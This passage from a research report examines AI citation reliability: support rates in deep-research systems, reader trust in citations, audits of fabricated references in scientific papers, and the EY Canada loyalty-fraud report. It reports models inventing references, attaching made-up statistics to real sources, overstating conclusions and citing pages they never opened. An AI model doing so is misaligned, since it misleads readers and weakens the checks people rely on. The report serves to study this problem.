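If the judge wrongly failed 10% of supported claims and wrongly passed 10% of unsupported ones, Codex's support rate would rise only from 54.1% to 55.1%, because the mistakes nearly cancel out. With 20% wrongly failed and 10% wrongly passed, it would rise to 63%. Reversing those two rates would lower it to 49%. This last case could also happen, because the judge was told to pass claims that were merely consistent with the page, and many claims are consistent with a vague page.

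The number of questions is also unclear. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a valid report for 83.3% of questions, which matches 25 out of 30 but no whole number out of 130. All 14 success rates are multiples of one-thirtieth, so each model may have answered only 30 questions. If so, gaps of a few points between adjacent models in the table mean little.

If we combine the harsher judge (20% wrongly failed, 10% wrongly passed) with the milder assumption about pairing, Codex's 54.1% rises to about 76%. Even then, a report with 40 citations would have around 10 unsupported ones.

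### DeepTRACE and the other estimates

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine services as the public uses them, using browser scripts to enter 303 questions. Of these, 168 were about contested public issues, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from specialists in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The results date from August 2025.

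The method splits each answer into statements and builds two grids, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. The first grid marks which sources the answer cites for which statements. The second marks which sources actually support which statements, according to an LLM judge. Comparing the grids gives two measures:

- **Citation accuracy**: of the citations given, the share in which the source supports the statement.
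- **Citation thoroughness**: of all the places where a listed source supports a statement, the share that the answer cites.

In the paper's worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are correct, so its accuracy is 57%. The sources support statements in ten places, and the answer correctly cites four of them, so its thoroughness is 40%. Six other measures cover one-sided answers, overconfidence, irrelevant statements, listed sources that the answer never cites, redundant sources, and statements that no listed source supports.

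| | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5 Deep Research** | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| **YouChat Deep Research** | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| **Copilot Think Deeper** | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| **Perplexity Deep Research** | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| **Gemini Deep Research** | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| **GPT-5 with web search** | 31.4% | 58.9% |

The figures need some care. The text of the paper gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3%, not 50.3%. Perplexity's two results are hard to reconcile unless most of its correct citations were attached to statements the judge had classed as irrelevant to the question. Venkit and colleagues left out the links to pages the software couldn't read, which were about 15% of the total. They also had people repeat 100 of the support judgments, and the results correlated moderately with the judge's, at 0.62.

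The services in the top and bottom rows both ran on GPT-5, answered the same questions and were scored by the same judge, yet their accuracy differed by 48 points. So the software around a model, which controls what it reads and when it cites, can matter more than the choice of model. *DeepResearch Bench* found a similar gap in citation accuracy between OpenAI's and Google's research products, which scored 75% and 78%, and an open-source agent running GPT-5, which scored 33%. This may partly explain the low PwC scores, which come from models running inside one agent. The same models might do better in their makers' own products.

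Reported rates also vary with the choice of denominator, even for the same set of reports. A study can measure the share of citations that support their claims, or the share of all claims that have a supporting citation. *ResearcherBench* (2025) found that sources supported 84% of the cited claims from OpenAI's Deep Research, but only 34% of the content had citations. Hirsch and colleagues found a similar gap in AI-Q, where 87.6% of citations supported their claims but only 64.5% of the sentences that needed a citation had adequate ones.

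Studies also differ in where they look for support. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, the citation directly after a claim supported it in 30–46% of cases. Many other claims had support in a page cited elsewhere in the same answer, or in a search result that the chatbot had read but never cited. At least 15–20% of claims had no support in any of these places, and the researchers also rated these claims the least factual. A checker who looks only at the nearest link will therefore mark many claims as unsupported even though the chatbot had evidence for them. These are still failures for the reader, because the link beside the claim doesn't lead to that evidence.

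Finally, a page can change after an agent reads it but before a checker does. The PwC team fetched the pages again after the agent had finished. Hirsch and colleagues used the copies saved in each system's log, which avoided both changed pages and new paywalls. Even so, the citations in one of their three systems, TrajectoryKit, adequately supported only 7.1% of the sentences that needed them. TrajectoryKit ran on a small model that often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

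In these other studies, citation accuracy for the best finished products was mostly between 75% and 85%. At that rate, 6 to 10 of the citations in a 40-citation report would not support their claims.

### Models released since mid-2026

The PwC study and DeepTRACE both cover models that their makers have since replaced. Two newer studies include later models, but neither reports a simple percentage of citations that support their claims.

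In October 2026 Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems, including ones running on GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. They looked for what they call smoothing, where a report's conclusion is firmer or broader than its sources support. This can happen even when each citation is sound. For instance, the sources might show that a method works in some conditions, while the report calls it the best approach.

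Their software picks out the main conclusions in a report. For each one, it searches all the cited documents twice, once for supporting evidence and once for evidence that limits or contradicts the conclusion. An LLM judge then scores the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the overstatement is serious enough to mislead.

Across four sets of questions, the two versions of GPT-5.6 reached that level in 23–32% of their conclusions, Opus 5.5 in 45–54%, Sonnet 5 in 46–60% and Gemini Deep Research in 85–93%. These rates may be too high, because a human reader who checked 73 conclusions agreed with only 62% of the judge's serious flags. They also cover only a report's main conclusions, where overstatement is most tempting, so they can't be used to estimate the share of bad citations.

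The study also recorded which pages the agents opened. On one set of questions, the smaller GPT-5.6 model, Luna, opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on the search tool's snippets, which for Luna were typically under 600 characters. A snippet is usually enough to show that a page is on topic, but it can easily leave out a condition or exception that changes the meaning. That would help explain why relevance scores are so much higher than support scores.

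Giving the models the full documents helped a little, and so did telling them to match their claims to the evidence. Doing both cut the share of seriously overstated conclusions from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5.

The other study, *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November and includes GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 scored 86 out of 100 for evidence and Claude Opus 5 scored 70, each running in its maker's research product. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46. The scores combine source quality with how well the evidence backs the report, so 86 doesn't mean that 86% of GPT-6's citations support its claims. The automated scoring also agreed with human readers less on evidence than on any other measure, matching their preference in 59% of comparisons. The software looked up only the claims that could affect a judgment, so the number of unsupported citations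 in a GPT-6 report is unknown.

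## Do readers trust an answer more because it has citations?

An unsupported citation does little harm to readers who open the source and see the problem, but more to those who take the citation itself as evidence and never look. Several experiments have tested to what extent readers do this.

### An experiment with random citations

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues recruited 303 people online in March 2024 and had each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers' website cut them to three sentences. Participants saw no citations, one or five. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and moving the mouse over it showed a web address.

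The website added citations only after an answer was finished, by searching Google for the answer's text and attaching the top results. For some participants, it replaced these with results for other people's questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about tax. After each answer, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

| Citations shown | Average trust | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
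| **None** | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| **One** | 8.10 | 959 |
| **Five** | 8.17 | 1,017 |

Readers trusted answers with citations significantly more than answers without, but five citations did no better than one. After adjusting for age, education, politics and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues found that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random citations scored 0.27 points lower than relevant ones, but still about 0.13 points higher than no citations.

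The paper reports that trust rose significantly even when the citations were random, but its figures support this only weakly. The difference was 0.13, with a margin of error of roughly 0.2 either way because the ratings varied so widely. The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

The gap between relevant and random citations is odd because participants could tell the two apart only by moving the mouse over a number, which they did for only about one answer in ten. To pull the average down by 0.27, they would have had to rate the answers they checked almost three points lower. They rated them 7.55 on average, roughly half a point below answers with relevant citations. Much of the gap may therefore come from chance differences between the groups, who also asked different questions. Differences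 of that size could have distorted the 0.39 as well.

Ding and colleagues counted each of these mouse movements as a check. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%), and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least once. These checks were limited, because a web address can show that a page is on the wrong subject but not whether it supports the answer.

Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers they checked. The experiment can't establish that checking lowered their trust, because they chose when to check. The paper's theory implies that doubt leads to checking. Following the philosopher Annette Baier, it treats trust as a willingness to stop monitoring someone, so people are more likely to check an answer they already doubt. Ratings did not fall on the questions after a check, even when the check had turned up a random page, which is consistent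 with this theory. Both effects could still occur with a single answer, if doubt prompted the check and an irrelevant address then confirmed the doubt.

### Larger studies of trust and preference

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 4,927 US adults. Each participant rated the same nine answers from Google's AI search, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines, but only a randomly chosen group saw the answers with links. Links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale and willingness to share the answer by 0.12. These effects are small but statistically significant.

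In some answers shown to the group with links, Li and Aral also replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by only 0.02, which is well within chance. They left any other links in those answers unchanged, so the finding covers only a single bad link. Readers might trust an answer less if all its references were invented.

The subject of the question seems to matter, though the studies disagree about how. Li and Aral found that citations had a clear effect on trust in answers about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but none for vaccines or healthcare. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) found that sources raised trust in answers to factual and technical questions, but that people largely ignored them on subjective questions. Li and Aral's vaccine result doesn't fit that pattern.

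A third large study looked at which answers people prefer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, ran a website where users typed in a question, read answers from two unnamed AI systems side by side, and voted for one. From over 12,000 votes they estimated how features of an answer relate to its chance of winning, using a model of this form:

log odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + β × (difference in the feature)

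A positive β means that voters tended to favour the answer with more of the feature. For the number of citations, β was 0.21, compared with 0.33 for length. Miroyan and colleagues also used an LLM to compare claims with the cited pages in about 800 conversations. β was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so voters favoured answers with more of either kind almost equally. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

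Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Longer answers tend to contain more citations of every kind, and voters like long answers, so length may explain some of the result. Some of the "irrelevant" pages also came close to the claim, and voters could easily have missed the difference.

### How often people open the source

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary, and they clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was a summary, compared with 15% when there wasn't. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, found that this difference remained after they allowed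 for the type of search and each person's habits.

The 1% figure may be slightly low, because the researchers counted only the first three links in each summary and recovered the summaries by repeating the searches in April. It is also a poor measure of misplaced trust, since someone who wants to know how long a film lasts has little reason to open a source.

People click on citations more often when the task depends on accuracy, but still not very often. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The highest click rate was about 12%, for ChatGPT, though satisfaction with most systems averaged over 4 out of 5. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard quiz questions along with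 an AI's answers. When links were available, participants clicked on at least one in 26% of cases, and 189 of the 308 never clicked.

Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy without making participants feel that they needed to check. When participants did check a fact, they often went to the same sources that Copilot had used, so checking can be less independent than it looks.

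### Doctors and law students

*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether professional training helps, in a study of five hospital physicians in Israel. In one stage, the physicians submitted 25 difficult cases and received four answers to each, three from AI systems and one that a researcher wrote without AI. All the answers had the same format, and the physicians didn't know which was which.

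The human answers averaged 16 citations each, and every cited source existed. The AI answers averaged 15, and 77% of the sources existed. The physicians rated the human answers somewhat higher for reliability, clarity and new information, but the median overall score was 4 out of 5 for both. Among the AI answers, satisfaction was only weakly related to citation quality. One model, OpenAI's o1, invented 65% of its references without any apparent effect on its ratings. The sample was small, with five physicians, and they rated the answers without using them to treat patients.

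*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gave physicians written dermatology cases and an AI assistant that displayed its sources. The physicians' accuracy improved overall. The study also concludes that physicians can rely on a displayed source instead of scrutinizing the answer, including when the assistant is wrong. But every physician saw citations, so the study can't separate the effect of the citations from the effect of the advice.

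The evidence for lawyers is thinner. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India, and those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. A bad experience may teach people to check, or people who check a lot may find more fabrications.

### Why citations used to say more about the author's work

Before AI, citing a source usually took some effort, because an author had to find it and normally read at least part of it. An author could invent a source, but this was risky because a published paper carries its author's name and has many readers. If each of 20 readers has a 10% chance of looking up a particular reference, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will.

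Authors who had done the research could therefore cite sources more easily than authors who hadn't, and readers could treat a citation as a sign of research without opening it. How much a sign like this is worth depends on how often it appears when the research is missing. Suppose that half of all claims rest on research, and that authors cite a source for 90% of those claims but only 20% of the others. A claim with a citation then has this chance of resting on research:

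(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 82%

If an AI system attaches a citation to 95% of its claims, whether or not it has found support for them, the same calculation gives 50%, which is what the reader would have guessed without the citation.

These numbers are invented, but the physicians' study comes close to a real case. The human and AI answers had almost the same number of citations, and nearly a quarter of the AI's did not lead to a source. The look of a reference doesn't help much either, since Seifi and Seyfi could identify many of the fabricated ones only by searching databases. A false reference is also less likely to be caught now, because a chatbot's answer often has just one reader. If that reader has the same 10% chance of checking it, a false reference would go unnoticed nine times out of ten.

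Human authors have also made citation errors, as the rate of misquotation in medicine shows. A human author's citation was good evidence that the source existed but weaker evidence that it supported the claim.

### The case for citations

A rise in trust is a mistake only if the answer doesn't deserve it. Neither Ding and colleagues nor Li and Aral tested whether citations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Kim and colleagues did, and their results favour citations. This is how often participants agreed with the AI when it gave a bare answer with no explanation:

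| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **No sources** | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| **With sources** | 73.4% | 68.2% |

Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Participants who clicked on a source answered correctly more often than those who didn't (60.1% vs. 49.2%), though they may have been more careful to begin with.

Two-thirds of participants still accepted the wrong answer when they were shown sources. When the AI also explained its answer, as chatbots usually do, sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by only about six points, from 82.8% to 76.9%. Kim and colleagues also used real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. Many AI citations don't meet that standard, even when the link works.

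Citations may help more when the evidence is easier to see. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that opened a small window showing the analysis behind a claim about data. Compared with no explanation, they made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less so. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) applies a similar idea to medicine by asking models to quote the exact passage that supports each claim. But in a study of 26 people, *PaperTrail* (2026) found that laying out the evidence claim by claim lowered trust in the AI but made no significant difference to how much participants relied on it. This may partly be because some of them had little time to edit their work.

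Citations also make errors easier to correct. If the Marrowby briefing says that revenue grew 12% and cites the annual report, a reader can check the report and find that the figure is 2%. Without the citation, the reader has to guess where the number came from, and failing to find it is weak evidence that it is wrong. Even an invented reference gives the reader something specific to search for. Removing citations from AI answers might reduce unwarranted trust, but readers would also lose the quickest way to find mistakes.

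### When the presence of a citation is informative

If a system leaves a sentence uncited when it finds no support for it, a reader who hasn't opened the source can take a citation as a good sign and a missing one as a warning. If the system is instructed to cite a source for every claim, neither means much. A long list of sources is no better a sign than a short one, because adding citations takes the system almost no extra work.

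A link that software copies directly from search results is good evidence that the page exists, but a reference that a model generates without searching is not.

A citation in a signed report can still mean what it used to if the signer opened the source and will answer for the claim. Readers can't tell from an AI-drafted report whether anyone has done this, so those who intend to rely on it have to ask.

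## How does a false citation spread once it is published?

Once someone copies a false citation from a chatbot's answer into a paper or a company report, other authors, search engines and AI systems can pick it up. The evidence is much better for some steps on this path than for others:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **From an AI draft into a published paper** | Measured by two large audits, which disagree on the scale |
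| **From a preprint into a journal** | Measured for one preprint site |
| **From one document into another** | Individual cases, with no overall rate |
| **From reference lists into search indexes** | Growth measured |
| **From published documents into AI answers** | Shown for a single question |
| **From published documents into new models** | Inferred |

### An audit of 111 million references

In May 2026, Yin and five colleagues published an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (social science and law) and a 10% sample of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The first three collections hold preprints, which are papers that authors post online before a journal has reviewed them.

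They checked only whether a work with the cited title exists. Software looked up each title in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of references. A small language model then removed entries that were unlikely to be academic works, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. Correcting badly extracted titles and searching again reduced it to 1.54%. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the titles that were still unmatched.

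A reference that fails all these searches may still be real, because some works are missing from every database. Yin and colleagues therefore don't label any individual reference as hallucinated. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and they treat that level as the normal rate of error. Their estimate is the excess above it:

hallucinated references = unmatched references − unmatched references expected at the pre-2023 rate

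These were the results for August 2025:

| | Share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| **arXiv** | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| **bioRxiv** | 0.21% | 478 |
| **SSRN** | 1.91% | 767 |
| **PubMed Central** | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The paper's headline figure is 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025, which is partly a projection because it assumes that the trends up to August continued through December. The figure also depends heavily on the 10% sample, since PubMed Central accounts for almost two-thirds of the August total.

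The method assumes that nothing except language models raised the unmatched share after 2022. This assumption has some support, since arXiv subfields where the writing shows more signs of AI use also have more hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44). But a model can garble the title of a real paper so badly that the search misses it. In Naser's audit, most of the near misses that a second model looked up were real papers. So some of the excess may be corrupted references rather than fabricated ones.

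Most of the affected papers have only a few such references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Removing the worst papers would therefore leave most of the problem. The papers also tend to come from small teams and from authors who had published relatively little before 2023, so fewer people could have noticed that a cited paper didn't exist.

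### What moderators and editors catch

arXiv's moderators decide which manuscripts appear on the site, but they don't systematically check references. Yin and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these were hallucinated, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the non-existent citations got through, because arXiv accepts far more manuscripts than it rejects. According to Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, arXiv now imposes a one-year ban on authors whose papers contain AI output that they obviously didn't check, such as invented references.

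To see what journals catch, the team compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions. The published versions kept 85.3% of the preprints' hallucinated references. The sample includes only papers that a journal accepted, so it doesn't show how many papers editors rejected because of their references. If a manuscript went through both filters at these rates, about 67% of its hallucinated references would remain (0.788 × 0.853), though the two rates come from different sites and fields.

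A journal's influence is only a limited guide to how reliable its citations are. In PubMed Central, the most influential tenth of journals had markedly lower rates of false citations, and the least influential tenth had higher ones. Among the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear pattern.

### Confirmed fabrications in medical papers

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for individual references that they could show were invented. They scanned 2,471,758 papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. They checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed number, out of 125.6 million in total.

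For each reference, software retrieved the record with that number and compared the two. Among the mismatches, another program removed those caused by poor text extraction, and a language model removed references that only abbreviated or reworded a real title. The software then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref (a registry of publications), OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If none of them had the work, the team counted the reference as fabricated.

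Researchers used an automated system that flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated. The share of papers with at least one such reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Three reviewers checked 500 entries and found the system was 91% precise, which suggests that roughly 360 of the 4,046 are false positives.

Here too, most papers had only one or two fabricated references (2,564 of the 2,810). CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes an extreme exception, a paper on a urological operation. Of its 30 references, 18 were invented, each tailored to the topic and credited to real urologists. The audit also found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to people who want publications. One pair of authors appeared on 11 papers in a single surgical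 journal in 2025, and these had 15 fabricated references on subjects as varied as gene editing and gut microbes.

Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of these papers at the time of the audit, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). They had acted on about 45, and some of those actions may not have been about the references.

Researchers disagree about what should happen to the rest. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), two former journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argue that any paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted, because authors are responsible for everything in their papers. David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health thinks the decision should depend on how much the study's results rely on the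 citation. Topaz agrees with Resnik and thinks a correction may be enough for a paper with one or two incidental fabrications.

Retracting a paper would warn readers more clearly than correcting it, but it would also discard sound results over a stray sentence in an introduction. Either remedy changes only that paper, so anyone who has already copied the reference would have to find out separately.

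### Why the audits differ by a factor of twenty

Topaz and colleagues report their rate per paper and Yin and colleagues report theirs per reference, so a comparison needs some arithmetic. In the last quarter of 2025, the Lancet audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The team could check about 39 references in each paper (97.1 million ÷ 2.47 million), so the rate per reference was

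51.3 ÷ (10,000 × 39) ≈ 0.013%

Yin and colleagues estimated 0.27% for PubMed Central in August 2025, about 20 times as high.

Topaz and colleagues excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed number, which may explain much of the gap. They describe these references as mostly websites, books and reports, but an invented paper has no PubMed number of its own, so many invented references are probably in this group too. A reader commenting below the Retraction Watch article makes the same point, and suggests that when an invented reference does have a number, the publisher's software may have attached it by mistake while looking for the nearest match.

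The excluded references could plausibly explain the gap, although neither study tested this. Each paper has about 51 references, so a rate of 0.27% implies about 0.14 hallucinated references per paper. The Lancet audit found 0.005. It excluded 11 or 12 references per paper, and roughly one in 90 of those would have to be invented to account for the other 0.13 or so.

The studies also differ in their standard of proof. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference only if it failed every test, and they measured how often their positive findings were right but not how many fabrications they missed. Yin and colleagues subtracted the old error rate and counted everything above it. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, shows how much the standard can matter. Its software and initial checks produced 464 candidates, but conservative checking by hand confirmed only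 30 as hallucinated. That drop isn't directly comparable, because many of the 464 may have been ordinary errors like those Yin and colleagues subtract.

The same study counts some references that the other two would not. One example has a real title and venue, but every author is wrong. Yin and colleagues would treat it as valid because the title exists.

The Lancet figure is best read as a minimum. The larger estimate is a better guide to the overall scale, but it is less clear what it includes. The true rate of fabrication in PubMed Central probably lies between them. In both audits, fabrication rises most steeply from around mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues attribute the timing to the delay between submission and publication. That can't be the whole explanation, because arXiv shows a similar pattern and posts papers without waiting for a journal. Yin and colleagues suggest that AI research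 assistants, which began to supply citations automatically at about that time, may have contributed.

### From one paper to the next

Authors sometimes copy a reference from another paper without opening the cited work. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (2025) points out that references to non-existent works circulated before language models existed. Once an invented reference appears in a published paper, it can spread through such copying, and readers may trust it more because it appears there.

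Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, came across one such reference as a journal editor. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026), he describes a submitted manuscript that credited him with a paper he had never written, "Education governance and datafication". When he searched for the title, he found it elsewhere with a different journal and different authors, himself and Nelli Piattoeva, with whom he has written other papers. By the time Tay wrote about the reference, Google Scholar showed 43 citations to it.

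Models may have generated some of these 43 citations independently. Someone who copies a reference normally keeps its authors and journal, so the different versions suggest that models produced the title more than once. Digital Humanities Now's summary of *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, a study of this same reference, describes such inventions as predictable, not random. If so, two people who ask similar questions could each receive a reference to the same non-existent paper, and the citation count doesn't distinguish these cases from copying.

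Topaz says in the Columbia Nursing statement that other papers and systematic reviews already cite some of the fabricated references found in the Lancet audit. The statement doesn't give a number.

### How search engines come to list papers that don't exist

Google Scholar lists works it has found online and works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. It labels the second kind "citation". According to Information Matters, a non-existent article can therefore turn up in a search because other papers cite it. A researcher who looks up the title finds an entry, perhaps with a citation count, and may conclude that the paper exists.

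Yin and colleagues measured how many references matched no real publication but already appeared in Google Scholar as references in other papers. The rate has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections. Some of this rise is automatic, because Google Scholar can create an entry whenever it indexes a paper with an invented reference. The rise shows that Google Scholar contains more phantom entries, but not how many people they have misled.

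These entries also make the audits less reliable. Yin and colleagues accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title. A phantom paper with 43 citations would pass that test, so their method is most likely to miss the fabricated references that have spread furthest. Topaz and colleagues also used Google Scholar in their final search and may have missed such references too.

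Sometimes an index attaches a false reference to a real person's record. Naddaf and Quill report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a dental journal had cited one of his publications. He didn't recognise the reference, though its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

AI-generated papers with genuine identifiers can get into the same indexes. 404 Media reports that anyone with a free account on Zenodo, a public research archive, can obtain a DOI, the standard permanent identifier for a publication. It quotes researchers who found AI-generated papers with real DOIs in Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar. A citation to such a paper would pass a check that the source exists, because the document is real even if nobody did the research it describes.

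### EY Canada's loyalty-fraud report

False sources can also spread through business reports and the news. In 2025, the Canadian branch of EY, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, published *Points of Attack*, a 44-page report on the theft of airline miles and other loyalty points. Consultants used it to market their cybersecurity services.

GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and invented references, examined the report in May 2026. It found that 16 of the 27 citations were hallucinated, according to Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations*. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* sets out eight of them, which fail in different ways. One cites a 2022 McKinsey report on loyalty economics that doesn't exist. Several link to error pages, though GPTZero concedes that one of the articles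 may have existed and been removed. Another links to a general TechCrunch page on loyalty programmes. GPTZero's count of 16 therefore probably includes dead and irrelevant links as well as fabricated references.

The report also contradicts itself. Its summary values all loyalty points at over $200 billion, with 30–50% of them unused. Six pages later, it values the unused points alone at $200 billion, which would make the total at least $400 billion. The reference list gives an untraceable Forbes article as the source for one claim and the non-existent McKinsey report for the other.

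GPTZero found the McKinsey reference, word for word, in a post that the trade magazine Financial IT had published about six months earlier. The post also makes a very similar claim about $200 billion in idle points. EY, or the AI system it used, may have copied both from that post. A model may instead have invented the same source twice, as seems to have happened with Williamson's paper, but the similar wording makes copying more likely.

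EY Canada promoted the report in a web article, *Reinforce loyalty program safeguards*, which repeated the $200 billion figure for unused points. News coverage followed in Australia, where Mascarenhas cited the report on 9 February 2026 in *Don't click that link*, a story about scams aimed at customers of the airline Qantas. The same text appears on the website of the Oberon Review, a regional newspaper, so the story was shared between newspapers. By GPTZero's own count, more than 60 newspapers carried it.

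The Australian story does not repeat the $200 billion figure or any of the invented sources. It says criminals value loyalty points, and thefts can go unnoticed for weeks or months because travellers rarely check their accounts. These claims may well be true. The story also attributes the phrase "shadow currency" to EY. The phrase does not appear in the text of the report, so it may come from EY's publicity.

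A day later, Aviation A2Z (2026) published its own version. It credited the "shadow currency" claim to an Australian newspaper, *The Leader*, and "a recent industry report", without naming EY. Its readers have no direct way to discover that the report was unreliable.

At each stage, the false references became harder to see. Checking the newspaper's citation would have shown that EY's report existed and said most of what the story claimed. Only someone who went on to check EY's own sources would have found the problem. (An invented case gains authority in much the same way if a judge repeats it in an order.)

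EY Canada removed the report after GPTZero published its findings. In a news article reposted by BIIA, a trade association, EY says that it is reviewing how the report came to be published and that the report was not connected to any client work. Removing the report doesn't correct the stories based on it, and it makes them harder to check. GPTZero also found only 5 accurate citations out of 45 in a report by another firm, KPMG, according to OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026).

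Coverage of these errors also introduced new ones. Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* gives the value of the unused points as $200 million instead of $200 billion. Information Age puts the share of faulty citations at more than 70%, although 16 out of 27 is 59%. It may have counted more kinds of error, or confused the figure with GPTZero's estimate that AI wrote 72% of the text. Retraction Watch reported the Lancet audit's 4,046 fabricated references as 4,406 in one passage. People have always made mistakes like these, and a reader can correct them quickly as long as the original is still available.

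### Back into AI systems

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a false claim soon after someone publishes it. GPTZero asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity how long it takes on average to detect loyalty fraud, and all three cited the EY report. The report gives 150 to 180 days, with no source. GPTZero chose the question knowing what the report said, so the test shows that chatbots can repeat such a claim, but not how often they do.

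In such cases the chatbot's citation can be accurate. The report exists and contains the figure, so the citation passes both an existence check and a support check, but the report itself has no valid source for the figure.

Future models may also learn false references from published papers. Yin and colleagues infer that they will, because developers often train models on the same open-access papers that the audit examined, but the researchers did not test this.

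Models are probably more likely to learn a false reference if dozens of papers repeat it. In Niimi's experiment, GPT-4.1's accuracy on real papers began to improve only at around 90 citations, so an invented reference that appears in one paper is unlikely to have much effect. If several models learned the same false reference, they would all give it, and a filter that accepts references when models agree would let it through.

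## What happens in healthcare when AI citations go unchecked?

Medical advice often depends on a small detail, such as a dose, a week of pregnancy or the age of the patients in a trial. A citation can lead to a real paper on the right subject that doesn't contain that detail. Fabricated references, like those in the neurocritical care study, are only part of the problem, and systems that search the web produce fewer of them. It is harder to measure whether real sources support the advice.

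### SourceCheckup and the models of 2024

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, April 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions with a program called SourceCheckup. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. The models date from 2024, so the results are a baseline and not a guide to current systems.

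The team had described the method in an earlier preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which covered five models and 1,200 questions. They downloaded 400 pages each from the Mayo Clinic's website for patients, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. They used GPT-4 to write one question from each page. Each model then answered the question and listed its sources.

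GPT-4 split every answer into separate statements, so a sentence giving the rate of a disease in men and in women became two. It then compared each statement with each source, and a statement passed if at least one source supported it. This rule is lenient because a statement could pass even if the answer cited the supporting source only for a different statement.

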